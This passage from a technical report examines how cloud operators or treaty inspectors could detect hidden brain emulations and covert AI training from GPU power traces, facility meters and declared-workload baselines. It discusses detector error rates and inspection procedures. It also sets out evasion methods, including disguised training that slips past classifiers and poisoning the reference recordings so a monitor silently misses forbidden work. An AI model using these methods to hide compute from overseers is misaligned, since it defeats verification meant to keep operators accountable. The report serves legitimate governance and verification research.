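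Replacing parts of the emulation with trained networks would make it look more like an AI workload. *Functional Connectome* (2022) describes earlier work by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron. The best fit needed seven hidden layers of 128 units each. When they removed one type of receptor from the neuron model, a single hidden layer was enough.

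Replacing every neuron in the cortical benchmark with such a network would take roughly 7.6 billion multiplications per time step, compared with some 96,000 spike deliveries. This assumes fully connected layers, where passing from one layer to the next takes 128 × 128 multiplications, so the six steps between seven layers take about 98,000 per neuron. Neurons of the same type could share one trained network, so the program could fetch the weights once and apply them to thousands of neurons. At two bytes per number, this allows up to about 64 operations per byte moved, nearly a thousand times the estimate for spike delivery. AI companies gain efficiency in the same way when they process many users' requests together.

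The spikes would still have to travel along stored synapses, so the scattered reads would remain. These reads are so inefficient that they might take a noticeable share of the time. But most of the arithmetic would be dense and regular, so a detector looking for a chip that does very little arithmetic would miss the job.

Somebody could go further and replace a whole brain region with one trained network. This would remove the region's individual synapses from memory, along with the scattered reads. It would also make the model less of an emulation, and whether the whole program still counted as one would depend on the chosen level of detail, which an operator can't determine from chip counters.

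An emulation might still differ from ordinary AI inference. A language model first processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then produces its answer a piece at a time, which is limited by memory. Jain and colleagues saw both phases in power readings taken while a Llama model ran. An emulation would have no prompt to process and would keep running whether or not anyone was talking to it. But AI companies also run long jobs that don't wait for users, such as generating training data overnight, and these could look just as steady.

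The proposed experiment should therefore include emulations written in machine-learning frameworks, with AI inference as their look-alikes, and report those results separately. A detector could do very well on NEST and similar simulators but still fail on these emulations, and a single average would hide that failure.

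## Reading electrical power

The GPU readings that Rahman and Tajdari used reach the operator through software on the machine, so a customer who controls the machine could alter them. A power meter outside the machine avoids this problem, but it produces only one number that changes over time. A monitor therefore has to identify the workload from how large the changes are and how often they repeat.

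### Why computation shows in power draw

A chip represents ones and zeros as electrical charge and uses energy whenever it switches between them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the standard formula:

P = αCV²f + P_static

C is the capacitance of the chip's circuits (how much charge they hold per volt), α is the fraction of that capacitance that switches in each clock cycle, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. P_static is the power the chip draws even when nothing switches. When a processor stops calculating and waits for data from memory, α falls and the chip draws less power.

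An observer can't use this formula in reverse to find out what a program did, because the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values involved and where the chip stores them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham cite estimates for an older generation of chips that range from 0.03 to 100 trillionths of a joule per operation. A few energy-intensive operations can therefore draw as much power as many that use little energy, so rhythms in the power are usually more informative than its average level.

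### Recognizing programs from a rack's current

In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) describe an early test, run between 2015 and 2017, aimed at catching people who misuse research supercomputers. They put a single sensor on the power supply of a 36-node rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and recorded the rack's current 120 times a second while running scientific benchmark programs 50 times each. They cut the recordings into two-second windows and trained a random forest on them.

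The classifier's F1 was above 85 percent for six of the ten programs, and perfect for three of those six. It did badly on programs whose current stayed nearly constant. One of these is CG, which is a look-alike for brain simulation because it solves equations using a mostly empty table. The classifier recognized only 3.3 percent of CG's samples. The current of a brain simulation that repeats its cycle thousands of times a second would probably look just as flat at 120 readings a second.

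Copos and Peisert also added recordings together to imitate a rack running several jobs. Average accuracy fell as they added more, but they could still identify MINIFE, a program that drew a lot of power, with about 93 percent precision and recall alongside ten others.

In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues tried a similar approach on an IBM server, using meters at the wall socket that took 200 readings a second. Their average F1 was 98 percent for shared-memory versions of the benchmarks, but 85 percent for message-passing versions. Neither study included a brain simulator.

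### A fast probe on one GPU

A sensor closer to the chip can record much faster changes. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of an H200, an Nvidia data center GPU, and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models in training and inference, 24 programs unrelated to AI, and the idle GPU.

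Their random forest distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have been 55 percent accurate. The classifier used 30 features, mostly the share of the signal in different frequency bands, and none depended on the absolute level of power.

Training was easiest to recognize during the optimizer update, when the program applies its calculated changes to the model. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit this step. That would explain why the power signal is quieter then than during the arithmetic before and after it. Nearly all the signal from AI work was below 20 kHz, and the phases of training differed most clearly below 200 Hz. Accuracy was still 94.6 percent at 38,000 samples a second, so a much slower instrument might be enough.

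Each non-AI program repeated one basic operation. Brain simulators use some of the same operations to deliver spikes, including reads and writes at random memory addresses and multiplication by a sparse matrix. The classifier would therefore probably label a brain simulator as non-AI too. Gargiulo and Kulp have released their recordings, so someone with a similar GPU and probe could add runs of NEST GPU and GeNN and test whether a classifier can recognize them.

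### The once-a-second cycle of AI training

Putting a probe on every GPU in a large data center would take a great deal of work. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether one meter for the whole facility would be enough to detect a large training run. They used simulated power traces because they had no recordings from a real multi-GPU facility.

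Their method relies on the drop in power whenever GPUs training a model together stop calculating to combine their results. The simulation follows Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which models a cycle that repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Calculation takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and power then falls by around 30 percent. Real clusters vary more. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured swings that repeat at intervals from one second to tens of seconds, and according to *EasyRider* (2026), the load of a large cluster may fall by 80 to 95 percent in a fraction of a second.

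A regular cycle produces a peak at one frequency, but the peak drifts when GPUs slow down or networks get congested. To follow it, Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. They cut each five-minute trace into overlapping 16-second pieces and measured the strength of each frequency in each piece. An algorithm then found the path through the pieces that stayed on the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for every jump between frequencies. Training produces a strong, continuous path, while inference produces fluctuations scattered over many frequencies, so even its best path scores poorly.

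At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the tracker detected every training run whose frequency was steady or drifted moderately, and 96 percent of those with the largest drift. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of steady runs but only 23 percent of runs with moderate drift. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

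These results apply to operators who make no effort to disguise their training. They also depend on how realistic the simulated power data is. The training data is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference data themselves and have not checked it against real recordings.

### What neuroscientists have measured

Neuroscientists have measured the power draw of real brain simulations, but they were calculating energy use, so they took readings infrequently. Kurth and colleagues read a server's power once a second while it ran the cortical benchmark in NEST. The server drew 200 watts at baseline. Running the simulation on 64 cores in one processor added 210 watts, and spreading it over 64 cores in two processors added 390. Using all 128 cores added only 330, perhaps because the cores had to share cache and spent more time waiting for memory. The total draw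 for the same simulation thus ranged from 410 to 590 watts depending on which cores it ran on, a setting unrelated to the brain being simulated.

Senk and colleagues compare systems by energy per synaptic event, which is the total energy used divided by the number of spike deliveries. A meter can't read this directly because it doesn't count deliveries. But it's possible to work back to the power that a meter would show:

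average power = energy per delivery × deliveries per simulated second ÷ real-time factor

The benchmark makes about 960 million deliveries per simulated second. The last column below is calculated from that figure.

| System running the cortical benchmark | Real-time factor | Energy per delivery (microjoules) | Implied power (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEST, 12 servers (2018) | 2.5 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
| SpiNNaker, 6 boards (2018) | 20 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
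| SpiNNaker, 12 boards (2019) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| NEST, 1 server (Kurth and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| NEST GPU, 1 gaming GPU (2023) | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs (2023) | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.92 |

The energy per delivery varies about 200-fold across these systems, but they all draw about as much power as one workstation to a dozen servers, so the level of power would not make them stand out.

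A human emulation would draw far more. If each of 100 trillion synapses received one spike per simulated second, at 0.1 microjoules per delivery, the emulation would need 10 megawatts to run in real time. This is a very rough extrapolation from a network with about 300,000 times fewer synapses, and it ignores the extra energy needed for communication between machines. Running the emulation slowly wouldn't cut the power in proportion, because the machines still have to hold the synapses in memory. An idle H100 draws about 100 watts, so the 25,000 H100s needed to store the synapses at 20 bytes each would draw 2.5 megawatts when idle, compared with a maximum of 17.5 megawatts. A customer who filled the memory of that many expensive GPUs and left them near idle for months would be unusual, and an operator could notice this without analyzing rhythms.

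### Where an emulation's rhythm would appear

If the machines running a simulation pause to exchange spikes, their power should follow the rhythm of the exchanges. The earlier formula for its frequency, with d for the simulated seconds between exchanges and q for the real-time factor, is:

f = 1 ÷ (d × q)

The table uses two values of d, the cortical benchmark's 0.1 milliseconds and a longer delay of 1.5 milliseconds.

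| Real-time factor | Rhythm if d = 0.1 ms | Rhythm if d = 1.5 ms | Time to simulate one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 kHz | 667 Hz | 1 day |
| 100 | 100 Hz | 6.7 Hz | 100 days |
| 1,000 | 10 Hz | 0.67 Hz | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 1 Hz | 0.067 Hz | 27 years |

A meter normally needs at least two readings per cycle, which gives these limits for the instruments described above.

| Meter | Rhythms it can resolve | Real-time factors covered if d = 0.1 ms | If d = 1.5 ms |
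|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a GPU's cable | 34 Hz to 5 MHz | Up to about 290 | Up to about 20 |
| Wall socket, 200 readings a second | Up to 100 Hz | 100 or more | 7 or more |
| Rack, 120 readings a second | Up to 60 Hz | 170 or more | 11 or more |
| Facility, 20 readings a second | Up to 10 Hz | 1,000 or more | 67 or more |
| Facility, 2 readings a second | Up to 1 Hz | 10,000 or more | 670 or more |
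| Once-a-second readings | Up to 0.5 Hz | 20,000 or more | 1,300 or more |

In practice, wall-socket and rack meters would do worse than this. A GPU can change its power draw within microseconds, but *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that its power supply holds the current drawn from the wall steady for one or two mains cycles. As a result, changes in a facility's power draw take at least about 50 milliseconds. Each cycle of a rhythm needs a rise and a fall, so the power supplies would probably smooth out most of any rhythm faster than about 10 Hz. Detecting a real-time emulation by this rhythm would therefore require a probe on the chip's side of the power supply.

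Nobody has shown that the rhythm is strong enough to detect even there. Among these studies, Schöfmann and colleagues reported the most frequent power readings of a brain simulation, taken from their Graphcore chips ten times a second. Their simulation ran 22.7 times faster than real time in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so it completed about 227,000 steps a second, and each reading covered more than 20,000 of them.

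Power draw may rise and fall with each simulation step. The phases of the loop use the processor differently, and Kurth and colleagues' readings suggest that waiting for memory noticeably lowers the power. On a GPU, the program also has to launch a new routine for each part of a step. According to Senk and colleagues, GeNN launches four per step for the cortical benchmark, and each launch takes at least 2.5 microseconds. In the fastest GeNN run they list, a step took 27 microseconds, so launches would account for more than a third of it. If the GPU draws less power during launches, the pattern would repeat about 37,000 times a second. That would help detect single-GPU simulations, which have no network traffic to watch. In simulations that run on several machines, however, processors often check constantly for messages while they wait, which keeps the power up and could hide the pauses.

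How regular the rhythm is depends on how the simulator keeps time. NEST starts each step as soon as it finishes the previous one, so steps with more spikes take longer and the frequency varies. The SpiNNaker system in *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, 2019) starts a new step every 0.1 milliseconds, regardless of how many spikes the previous step had. The timers on its 12 boards agreed to within 5 microseconds. A system like this might produce a sharp peak at 10 kHz. An emulation that controlled a robot, or talked to people at normal speed, would also have some reason to run on a fixed clock.

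### When a slow simulation would resemble training

The tracker that Kimpson and colleagues built detects a regular cycle, whatever produces it. In a related test, they gave three classifiers simulated traces of a non-AI program with a training-like cycle, and all three labeled every trace as training. A brain simulation with a deep enough cycle between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz could cause the same error.

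For the 0.1-millisecond step, this would happen at real-time factors between about 6,700 and 20,000. One day of simulated life would then take 18 to 55 years, so nobody is likely to run an emulated person that slowly. With d at 1.5 milliseconds, the range is 440 to 1,330, or roughly one to four years per simulated day. That might suit a neuroscientist who wants only ten seconds of activity, which would take less than four hours.

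Faster simulations could overlap with a different part of training's signal. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that the high-power phase of training can contain quicker fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz. A simulation with a 1.5-millisecond delay would fall in this band at real-time factors from 22 to 133. The Digital Brain ran at a factor of 65, so its rhythm would be near 10 Hz if it had such a delay. The slower cycle might help tell the two apart, since training also has it and a brain simulation need not.

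Some grid operators already pay attention to these frequencies, for reasons unrelated to AI policy. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that Southern Company, a US utility, limits how much a facility's power may fluctuate between 0.1 and 55 Hz. Checking compliance requires a meter that can measure that range. An unexplained rhythm in the meter's readings could be a reason to ask questions if the customer had declared work that shouldn't produce one, though it would not identify a brain simulation.

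### The rhythms of the simulated brain

As suggested earlier, the load on a chip might follow the slow waves of deep sleep, which occur about once a second. It might also follow faster brain rhythms, such as the alpha waves that occur about ten times a second when a person rests with closed eyes. If so, a rhythm with frequency F would appear in the chip's power draw at frequency F ÷ q. Nobody appears to have tested this.

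If this is right, a facility meter might detect an emulation even when its loop runs much too fast for the meter to pick up. Slow waves in a real-time emulation would appear at 1 Hz, as would alpha waves in an emulation running ten times slower. Unfortunately, 1 Hz is in the middle of the frequency range for power swings from AI training.

The number of spikes per step varies. In the cortical benchmark, where about 25 neurons fire in a typical step, Rhodes and colleagues counted peaks of 55 spikes from excitatory neurons and 38 from inhibitory ones.

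More spikes mean more work per step, but not always more power. On systems that start steps at fixed intervals, processors that finish early can idle until the next step, so a burst of spikes should raise power by reducing idle time. NEST doesn't idle between steps, so a burst would make the step longer. Most of the extra time goes to delivering spikes, which involves waiting for memory, so average power might barely change or even fall. The brain rhythm might then show up more clearly as variation in the loop's frequency than as a change in power.

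The signal could also cancel out in a large brain. If a thousand regions fluctuated independently, their total power would fluctuate only about 3 percent as much, in percentage terms, as the power of a single region. Slow waves involve much of the cortex at once, so they should cancel out less than waking activity.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by running a model that produces slow waves on a server with a meter taking 20 readings a second, then repeating the run at half the speed. Any peak caused by the simulated brain should move to half its original frequency, while a peak caused by the hardware should stay roughly where it was. Kimpson and colleagues found a hardware peak between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz on an Nvidia A100, caused by the GPU's own power management. The frequency of the loop should also halve, so its ratio to the frequency of the brain rhythm should be the same at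 any speed. A classifier could use that ratio without knowing the real-time factor, provided its instruments could record both rhythms.

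## False alarms, rare targets and checks against declared work

Researchers usually test detectors on collections of runs in which the target is common. For example, more than 60 percent of the runs in Rahman and Tajdari's study were AI training. Emulations would be a tiny fraction of the jobs in a real cloud, if there were any. Nearly all the alarms there could be false, even with a detector that does very well in the laboratory.

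### Ten emulations in a million jobs

Suppose a cloud runs a million jobs and ten of them are emulations. Nobody has measured error rates for an emulation detector, so this example uses the rates Rahman and Tajdari reported for AI training, a detection rate of 98.9 percent and a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent.

true alarms = 10 × 0.989 ≈ 10

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.0306 ≈ 30,600

About one alarm in 3,100 would be real. If each alarm took an hour to check, checking them all would take 15 people a year.

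People often forget to account for how rare the target is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because healthy people with wrong results far outnumber the sick.

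The same reasoning gives a simple formula for emulations:

odds that an alarm is real = (emulations ÷ other jobs) × (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate)

With the borrowed rates, an alarm multiplies the odds that a job is brain emulation by 32. That would be strong evidence about a job that already looked suspicious, but here the odds start at about 1 to 100,000. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. Raising the detection rate would hardly help, because it is already close to 100 percent.

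Axelsson arrived at the same figure for a small computer network in which two break-ins a day affect 20 of a million log entries. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms would be real if the detector caught every break-in, and 58 percent if it caught only 70 percent of them. He doubted that any detector could achieve a rate that low. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), machine learning has helped only slightly. Most detectors that use it still have false-positive rates of around 1 in 100, and rare exceptions reach 1 in 1,000.

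Axelsson also expected that a security officer who kept responding to false alarms would start to ignore all alarms, including the real ones. A search for human emulations would have this problem from the start, because none exists yet and every alarm would be false, however good the detector.

### Screening in stages

An operator can raise the share of alarms that are real by filtering jobs before running the detector. Suppose a memory threshold cuts the million jobs to 1,000 and keeps all ten emulations. The detector then raises about 10 true alarms and 990 × 0.0306 ≈ 30 false ones. A quarter of the alarms are real, and one person could check all 40 in a week.

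This example is optimistic in several ways. It applies the borrowed rates to jobs that pass the screen, but the screen removes easy cases such as small web servers and leaves large AI jobs and physics simulations. If the detector wrongly flagged 10 percent of those, there would be 99 false alarms instead of 30. The example also treats every emulation as big enough to pass the screen, but fly emulations, and probably mouse emulations, are too small. Rahman and Tajdari also measured their rates on 30-second windows, not on whole jobs. A week-long job contains 20,160 such windows, so at a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent the detector would flag about 600 of them even if the job were not an emulation.

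An operator would therefore need a rule for combining windows, such as raising an alarm only when at least three of five consecutive windows look suspicious. If errors occurred independently, this rule would cut the false-positive rate from 3.06 percent per window to about 0.03 percent per group of five. But a program that resembles an emulation in one window will probably resemble one in the next, so the real improvement would be smaller.

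The operator can also make the detector stricter by raising its alarm threshold. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier estimates the probability that each window is training. They expect a regulator to set a low threshold to catch everything and a cloud company to set a high one to avoid bothering customers. Among the 1,000 screened jobs, a strict setting that caught half the emulations and flagged one in a thousand of the other jobs would produce five true alarms and one false one. Nobody knows whether an emulation detector could be that accurate.

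Later stages can also clear false alarms from earlier ones. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026) describes a system that monitors a computing cluster for faults. On one machine, a new job raised the power draw from 690 watts to bursts of nearly 915, and the first stage marked this as unusual. The second stage classified the job's behavior as routine and the third detected no physical inconsistency in the readings, so the system did not alert the operator. For this to work, the later stages need information that the earlier ones didn't use. Each stage can also miss real targets. If three stages each catch 90 percent of targets and their misses are unrelated, together they catch about 73 percent.

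### Learning what permitted work looks like

In another case from the same cluster, a test made a machine with no assigned job draw an extra 130 watts for four hours. The system raised an alert that covered the same four hours. It didn't have to identify the cause of the extra power, because the machine should have been idle.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed a similar approach for AI treaties. Inspectors would get temporary access to a facility's code, so they would know what the chips were running while they recorded power, memory traffic and other readings. After they gave up that access, a classifier would compare later readings with the recordings. If any didn't match, inspectors would review the code to find out whether the operator had broken the rules or started a new kind of permitted work.

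This has a big advantage in a search for emulations, because the monitor only has to learn what permitted work looks like and needs no example of an emulation.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the approach in November using 23.4 hours of recordings from a current probe on one H200 GPU. The declared work was a small language model reading prompts or generating text, plus idle time. Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and fitted a model called an isolation forest to the declared work alone. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the windows at random and gives high scores to unusual ones, which are quickly separated from the rest. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 95 percent of windows fell below in separate recordings of declared work.

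The check flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows of hidden training, including training disguised in five different ways, although Kimpson had fitted it without any examples of training. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor, using the three-out-of-five rule, on declared text generation with embedded episodes of training that lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor caught all 188 episodes that the recordings captured in full, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

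That last figure mostly reflects idle time. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated text for less than half an hour. There were no false alarms during text generation, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even at one false alarm every 8.8 hours per GPU, separate monitors on the 25,000 GPUs that a human emulation might fill would produce about 2,800 false alarms an hour. An operator would therefore have to look for alarms that occurred on many GPUs at once.

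Kimpson also ran undeclared programs that had nothing to do with AI, including some limited by memory speed. The monitor's alarm was on for 99.8 percent of the time they ran. Kimpson didn't try a brain simulator. The monitor would presumably flag one too, but the alarm would show only that the GPU was doing something undeclared.

### How the recordings can fail

The check depends on the quality of its reference, the recordings that Kimpson used to fit the model and set the threshold. If a permitted workload is missing from both sets of recordings, the check produces obvious false alarms. When Kimpson used only text generation in both sets, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the GPU's idle time. Such a monitor is useless, but the verifier can see the problem and record the missing work.

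Silent failures are more dangerous because they give a verifier no reason to doubt the monitor. Kimpson next fitted the model to text generation only, but included idle time in the recordings that set the threshold. Idle time was so unlike text generation that its high scores pushed the threshold above the scores for training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

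An operator could deliberately make the monitor fail silently by running forbidden work while inspectors record the data used to set it up. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold was enough to hide a run in which training and inference shared the GPU. When training made up 7 percent of the other set of windows, which was used to fit the model, the monitor completely missed a separate run of ordinary training. Someone hiding an emulation could try this by keeping it running during the recording session.

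Verifiers can check for silent failure by running a positive control, a workload the monitor should flag. The working monitor flagged all of Kimpson's known training, while the one that failed because of idle time flagged 0.17 percent. But the control has to resemble whatever someone might hide. After Kimpson added the 18 windows, the monitor still flagged over 99 percent of ordinary training but missed the shared run completely. For emulations, the obvious control is a brain simulation, preferably several from different simulators, with some sharing the GPU with permitted work. Using different simulators matters because a monitor that caught NEST GPU might still miss an emulation written like an AI model.

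Recordings can also go out of date. In a rough test, a reference made from a few minutes of text generation on one day flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. Kimpson therefore recommends recording over several sessions.

### Public clouds and audited facilities

This approach suits a facility that runs the same few workloads repeatedly. Scher and Thiergart expect that many AI chips will run a small number of popular models, each of which could have its own recorded signature. In a public cloud, customers constantly start new programs without telling anyone, and each new type of work would need another recording session with access to the code. Most alarms would mean only that a customer had changed software. Kimpson notes that abnormal behavior is hard to spot when permitted behavior is open-ended, and that an agreement can avoid this problem by requiring operators to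 declare everything they run.

A cloud company could still use the method on its largest customers. If screening by size leaves 1,000 jobs, the company could ask customers to declare each one, as Heim and colleagues suggest. Someone would then have to work out what readings each declared job should produce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. The verifier can run the declared workload on similar hardware of its own, which requires customers to hand over their code. Alternatively, the operator can calculate the readings from a model of the workload, which requires some trust in the operator's calculations.

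Suppose an audited facility lawfully hosts one declared emulation of a consenting person. An illicit second copy would run the same program on much the same data, so its signature would match the declared copy's. To catch it, a monitor would have to measure how much computing the facility did as well as what kind. Baker and colleagues discuss this sort of accounting for AI, with compute measured in chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). To avoid false alarms, a verifier has to estimate permitted use generously, which leaves room for hidden work. At a facility with 25,000 H100s, a 10 percent allowance would amount to 2,500 chips, which is far too few to hold a second human emulation in memory but more than enough for a mouse emulation.

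### From alarm to finding

After an alarm, a monitor can take further steps, each more revealing but more intrusive for the customer than the last. The order below broadly follows Heim and colleagues' list of data that providers could use, which runs from billing records to code. This report adds questions, memory scans and supervised tests.

| Step | What the monitor could learn | Added intrusion |
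|---|---|---|
| Check billing records | Whether the job has enough memory for an emulation | None, since the provider already holds them |
| Examine power, network and chip readings | Whether the job resembles a brain simulation or departs from declared work | Reveals something about how the customer works |
| Ask the customer | The stated purpose, software and source of the data | Innocent customers have to explain themselves |
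| Scan memory for known software or data | Whether a known simulator or a registered brain is present | The provider reads the customer's memory |
| Run the declared work under supervision | Whether it really produces the observed readings | Inspectors see the code, though they can use harmless data |
| Inspect all code and data | Whether the wiring comes from a brain, and perhaps whose | Exposes trade secrets and possibly a person's memories |

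The strength of the evidence should limit how far a monitor goes. If one alarm in 3,100 is real, even asking each flagged customer a question would bother thousands of uninvolved customers for each emulation found. If one in four is real, a question seems reasonable, but a forced search would still expose three uninvolved customers for each emulation found. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 40 alarms are real, and that questions clear 27 of the 30 false alarms and none of the real ones. Ten of the remaining 13 cases would then be real, which is a much stronger case for an inspection. However, a thief with a good cover story might also be cleared. An inspection would need the customer's permission or a legal order, because Heim and colleagues report that providers otherwise look at customer data only when necessary to keep their clusters running.

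Kimpson suggests handling alarms the way nuclear inspectors handle unresolved questions. The IAEA, the international agency that inspects civilian nuclear sites, describes the procedures in its 2022 safeguards glossary. When something needs clarification, the agency first assesses whether it is a possible anomaly. Inspectors can request "complementary access" to resolve a question about what a country has declared. They normally give at least 24 hours' written notice with reasons, or two hours if they are already visiting the site. The country can ask for "managed access", which protects commercial secrets but must still let inspectors reach a credible conclusion.

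Advance notice of inspections wouldn't work well for emulations. Nuclear inspectors can take environmental samples, but a deleted program may leave little trace, and a customer with encrypted data could make it unreadable in seconds by destroying the key. That would destroy the evidence and perhaps the emulation that was being harmed.

Secrets would also be harder to protect, because a person's memories could remain sensitive for life. For AI, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site with limited contact with their home country, but only for a time, because AI secrets could be obsolete within months or a couple of years.

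Stopping a flagged job could itself do harm. Heim and colleagues list turning off a workload and reducing its computing power among the ways a provider could enforce rules. If the workload is an AI training run, the customer loses time and money. Turning off an emulation might end a life, or interrupt one if a saved copy exists. Saving a copy as evidence would create another copy that the person never agreed to. An operator would need a policy on stopping and copying possible emulations before the first alarm.

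### What a correct alarm leaves open

Even if the detector correctly identifies a large brain simulation, the readings may not show whether its wiring came from a random rule or from a person's brain. Kimpson found something similar with AI training. In one run, the GPU did all the training calculations but discarded every change to the model, so the model learned nothing. The check still flagged every window, as it did for real training.

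An inspector with access to the synapse data might be able to tell whose brain it was by comparing the data with known connectomes, but that wouldn't show how accurate the emulation was. Researchers can measure accuracy by comparing the model's activity with recordings not used to build it, or by giving the model a real or simulated body and comparing its behavior with the original's. An inspector who finds a stranger's stolen brain data is unlikely to have such recordings, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field has no standard tests. Even an inaccurate copy of a person might be able to suffer, so a poor result wouldn't settle the welfare question.

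None of these measurements shows whether an emulation feels anything. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave consciousness out of their report. Sandberg, who favors caution, and Seth, who ties consciousness to living systems, could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the emulation might be suffering.

Even someone who is sure that emulations can feel couldn't judge their welfare from the outside. An emulated mouse in pain and one on Sandberg's virtual painkillers would presumably have different firing patterns, but they could run on the same simulator with the same synapses in memory, and nobody has shown that power or network readings could distinguish them. To find out whether an emulation was suffering, an inspector would have to examine the simulated brain's activity or, if the emulation was human, ask it.

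## How far disguise defeats detection, and what it costs

Most of the detection rates so far come from jobs that nobody was trying to hide, but someone running a stolen copy of a person would have good reason to hide it. Nobody appears to have published a test of a detector on a disguised brain simulation, let alone an emulation. The closest evidence comes from AI training, where researchers have disguised their own jobs and then tried to detect them.

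### Results for disguised AI training

Rahman and Tajdari tested their GPU classifier in five rounds. In each round they devised new disguises, measured how many got past the classifier, and retrained it on them. They ended up with 20 families of disguise.

In the second round, a classifier trained only on undisguised work had a detection rate of 0 to 91 percent, depending on the disguise. After training on a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. A real monitor would also face unfamiliar disguises, so Rahman and Tajdari held out each family of disguises in turn and trained the classifier on the rest. Accuracy averaged 95.2 percent on unfamiliar disguises whose designers had no access to the classifier. When the designers had studied its inner workings, the detection rate was only 43 to 87 percent.

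The classifier did much better when a job used several GPUs, catching at least 99.6 percent of disguised training. GPUs that train a model together have to exchange data, which gives the classifier more evidence. A human emulation would also run on many GPUs that exchange data, so this result is mildly encouraging for detecting one. But the classifier had learned from the traffic of AI training, which may look nothing like the spikes that an emulation's GPUs would exchange.

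Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises against their probe on a GPU's power cable. For each disguise, they used a classifier trained on the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. Adding a rule that detects one particular phase of AI training raised the last figure to at least 98 percent, but that rule has no obvious counterpart for emulations. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so a run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

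A facility meter sees less detail, but it can keep watching. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the best-hidden training escaped detection in 73 percent of five-minute recordings. To judge a whole day, they combined the recordings. For each one they calculated p, the chance that a facility without the hidden run would score at least as high, and turned it into a measure of evidence:

evidence = 1 ÷ (2√p)

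The test multiplied these values together and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A recording with p = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, so five in a row would be enough to raise the alarm. An unremarkable recording with p = 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7, so a series of them gradually offsets earlier increases.

This test caught 44 percent of the best-hidden runs within an hour and 87 percent within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. Waiting longer would not have helped with most of the others, because the evidence from them didn't grow over time on average. To train an equally good model, the operator needed 93 percent more computing under one disguise and 267 percent more under another. Kimpson and colleagues measured these increases on a model with only 30 million parameters, and the figures may differ for the largest models.

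### Why training is hard to hide

The backward pass, which calculates how to change the model, accounts for about two-thirds of the computation in training. Rahman and Tajdari point out that an operator can move this work around or do less of it, but skipping it entirely would leave the model untrained.

A power meter can't measure the extra work precisely, though. Kimpson and colleagues examined this in their study of covert computing, which asks how much hidden computation a meter can rule out if it records only total energy. Their limit has this general form:

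most hidden work = energy the verifier can't account for ÷ least energy per hidden operation

On an Nvidia A100, one declared operation might use anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule. A verifier has to allow for the higher figure, so any of that energy the declared work doesn't use could power hidden operations, which might need as little as 0.51 trillionths of a joule each.

The chip's speed also limits how much hidden work can fit. With both limits, the meter might still fail to rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for declared work. (The figure can exceed 1 because the chip does some kinds of arithmetic faster than the declared kind.) In experiments, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of that capacity. The limit falls to 0.059 under many favorable assumptions, including that the verifier can rerun the declared work and observe the chip's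 clock speed. No verifier can yet observe the clock speed in a way that an uncooperative owner couldn't falsify.

Even the strictest limit, 0.059, could leave room for a brain simulation by this measure, since CerebroSim used only about 1.1 percent of its machine's peak arithmetic rate. Its energy use would be harder to hide, since much of the energy presumably went into moving data. A useful limit for emulations would have to count synapses read or bytes moved, and nobody seems to have calculated one.

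### What an emulation can't do without

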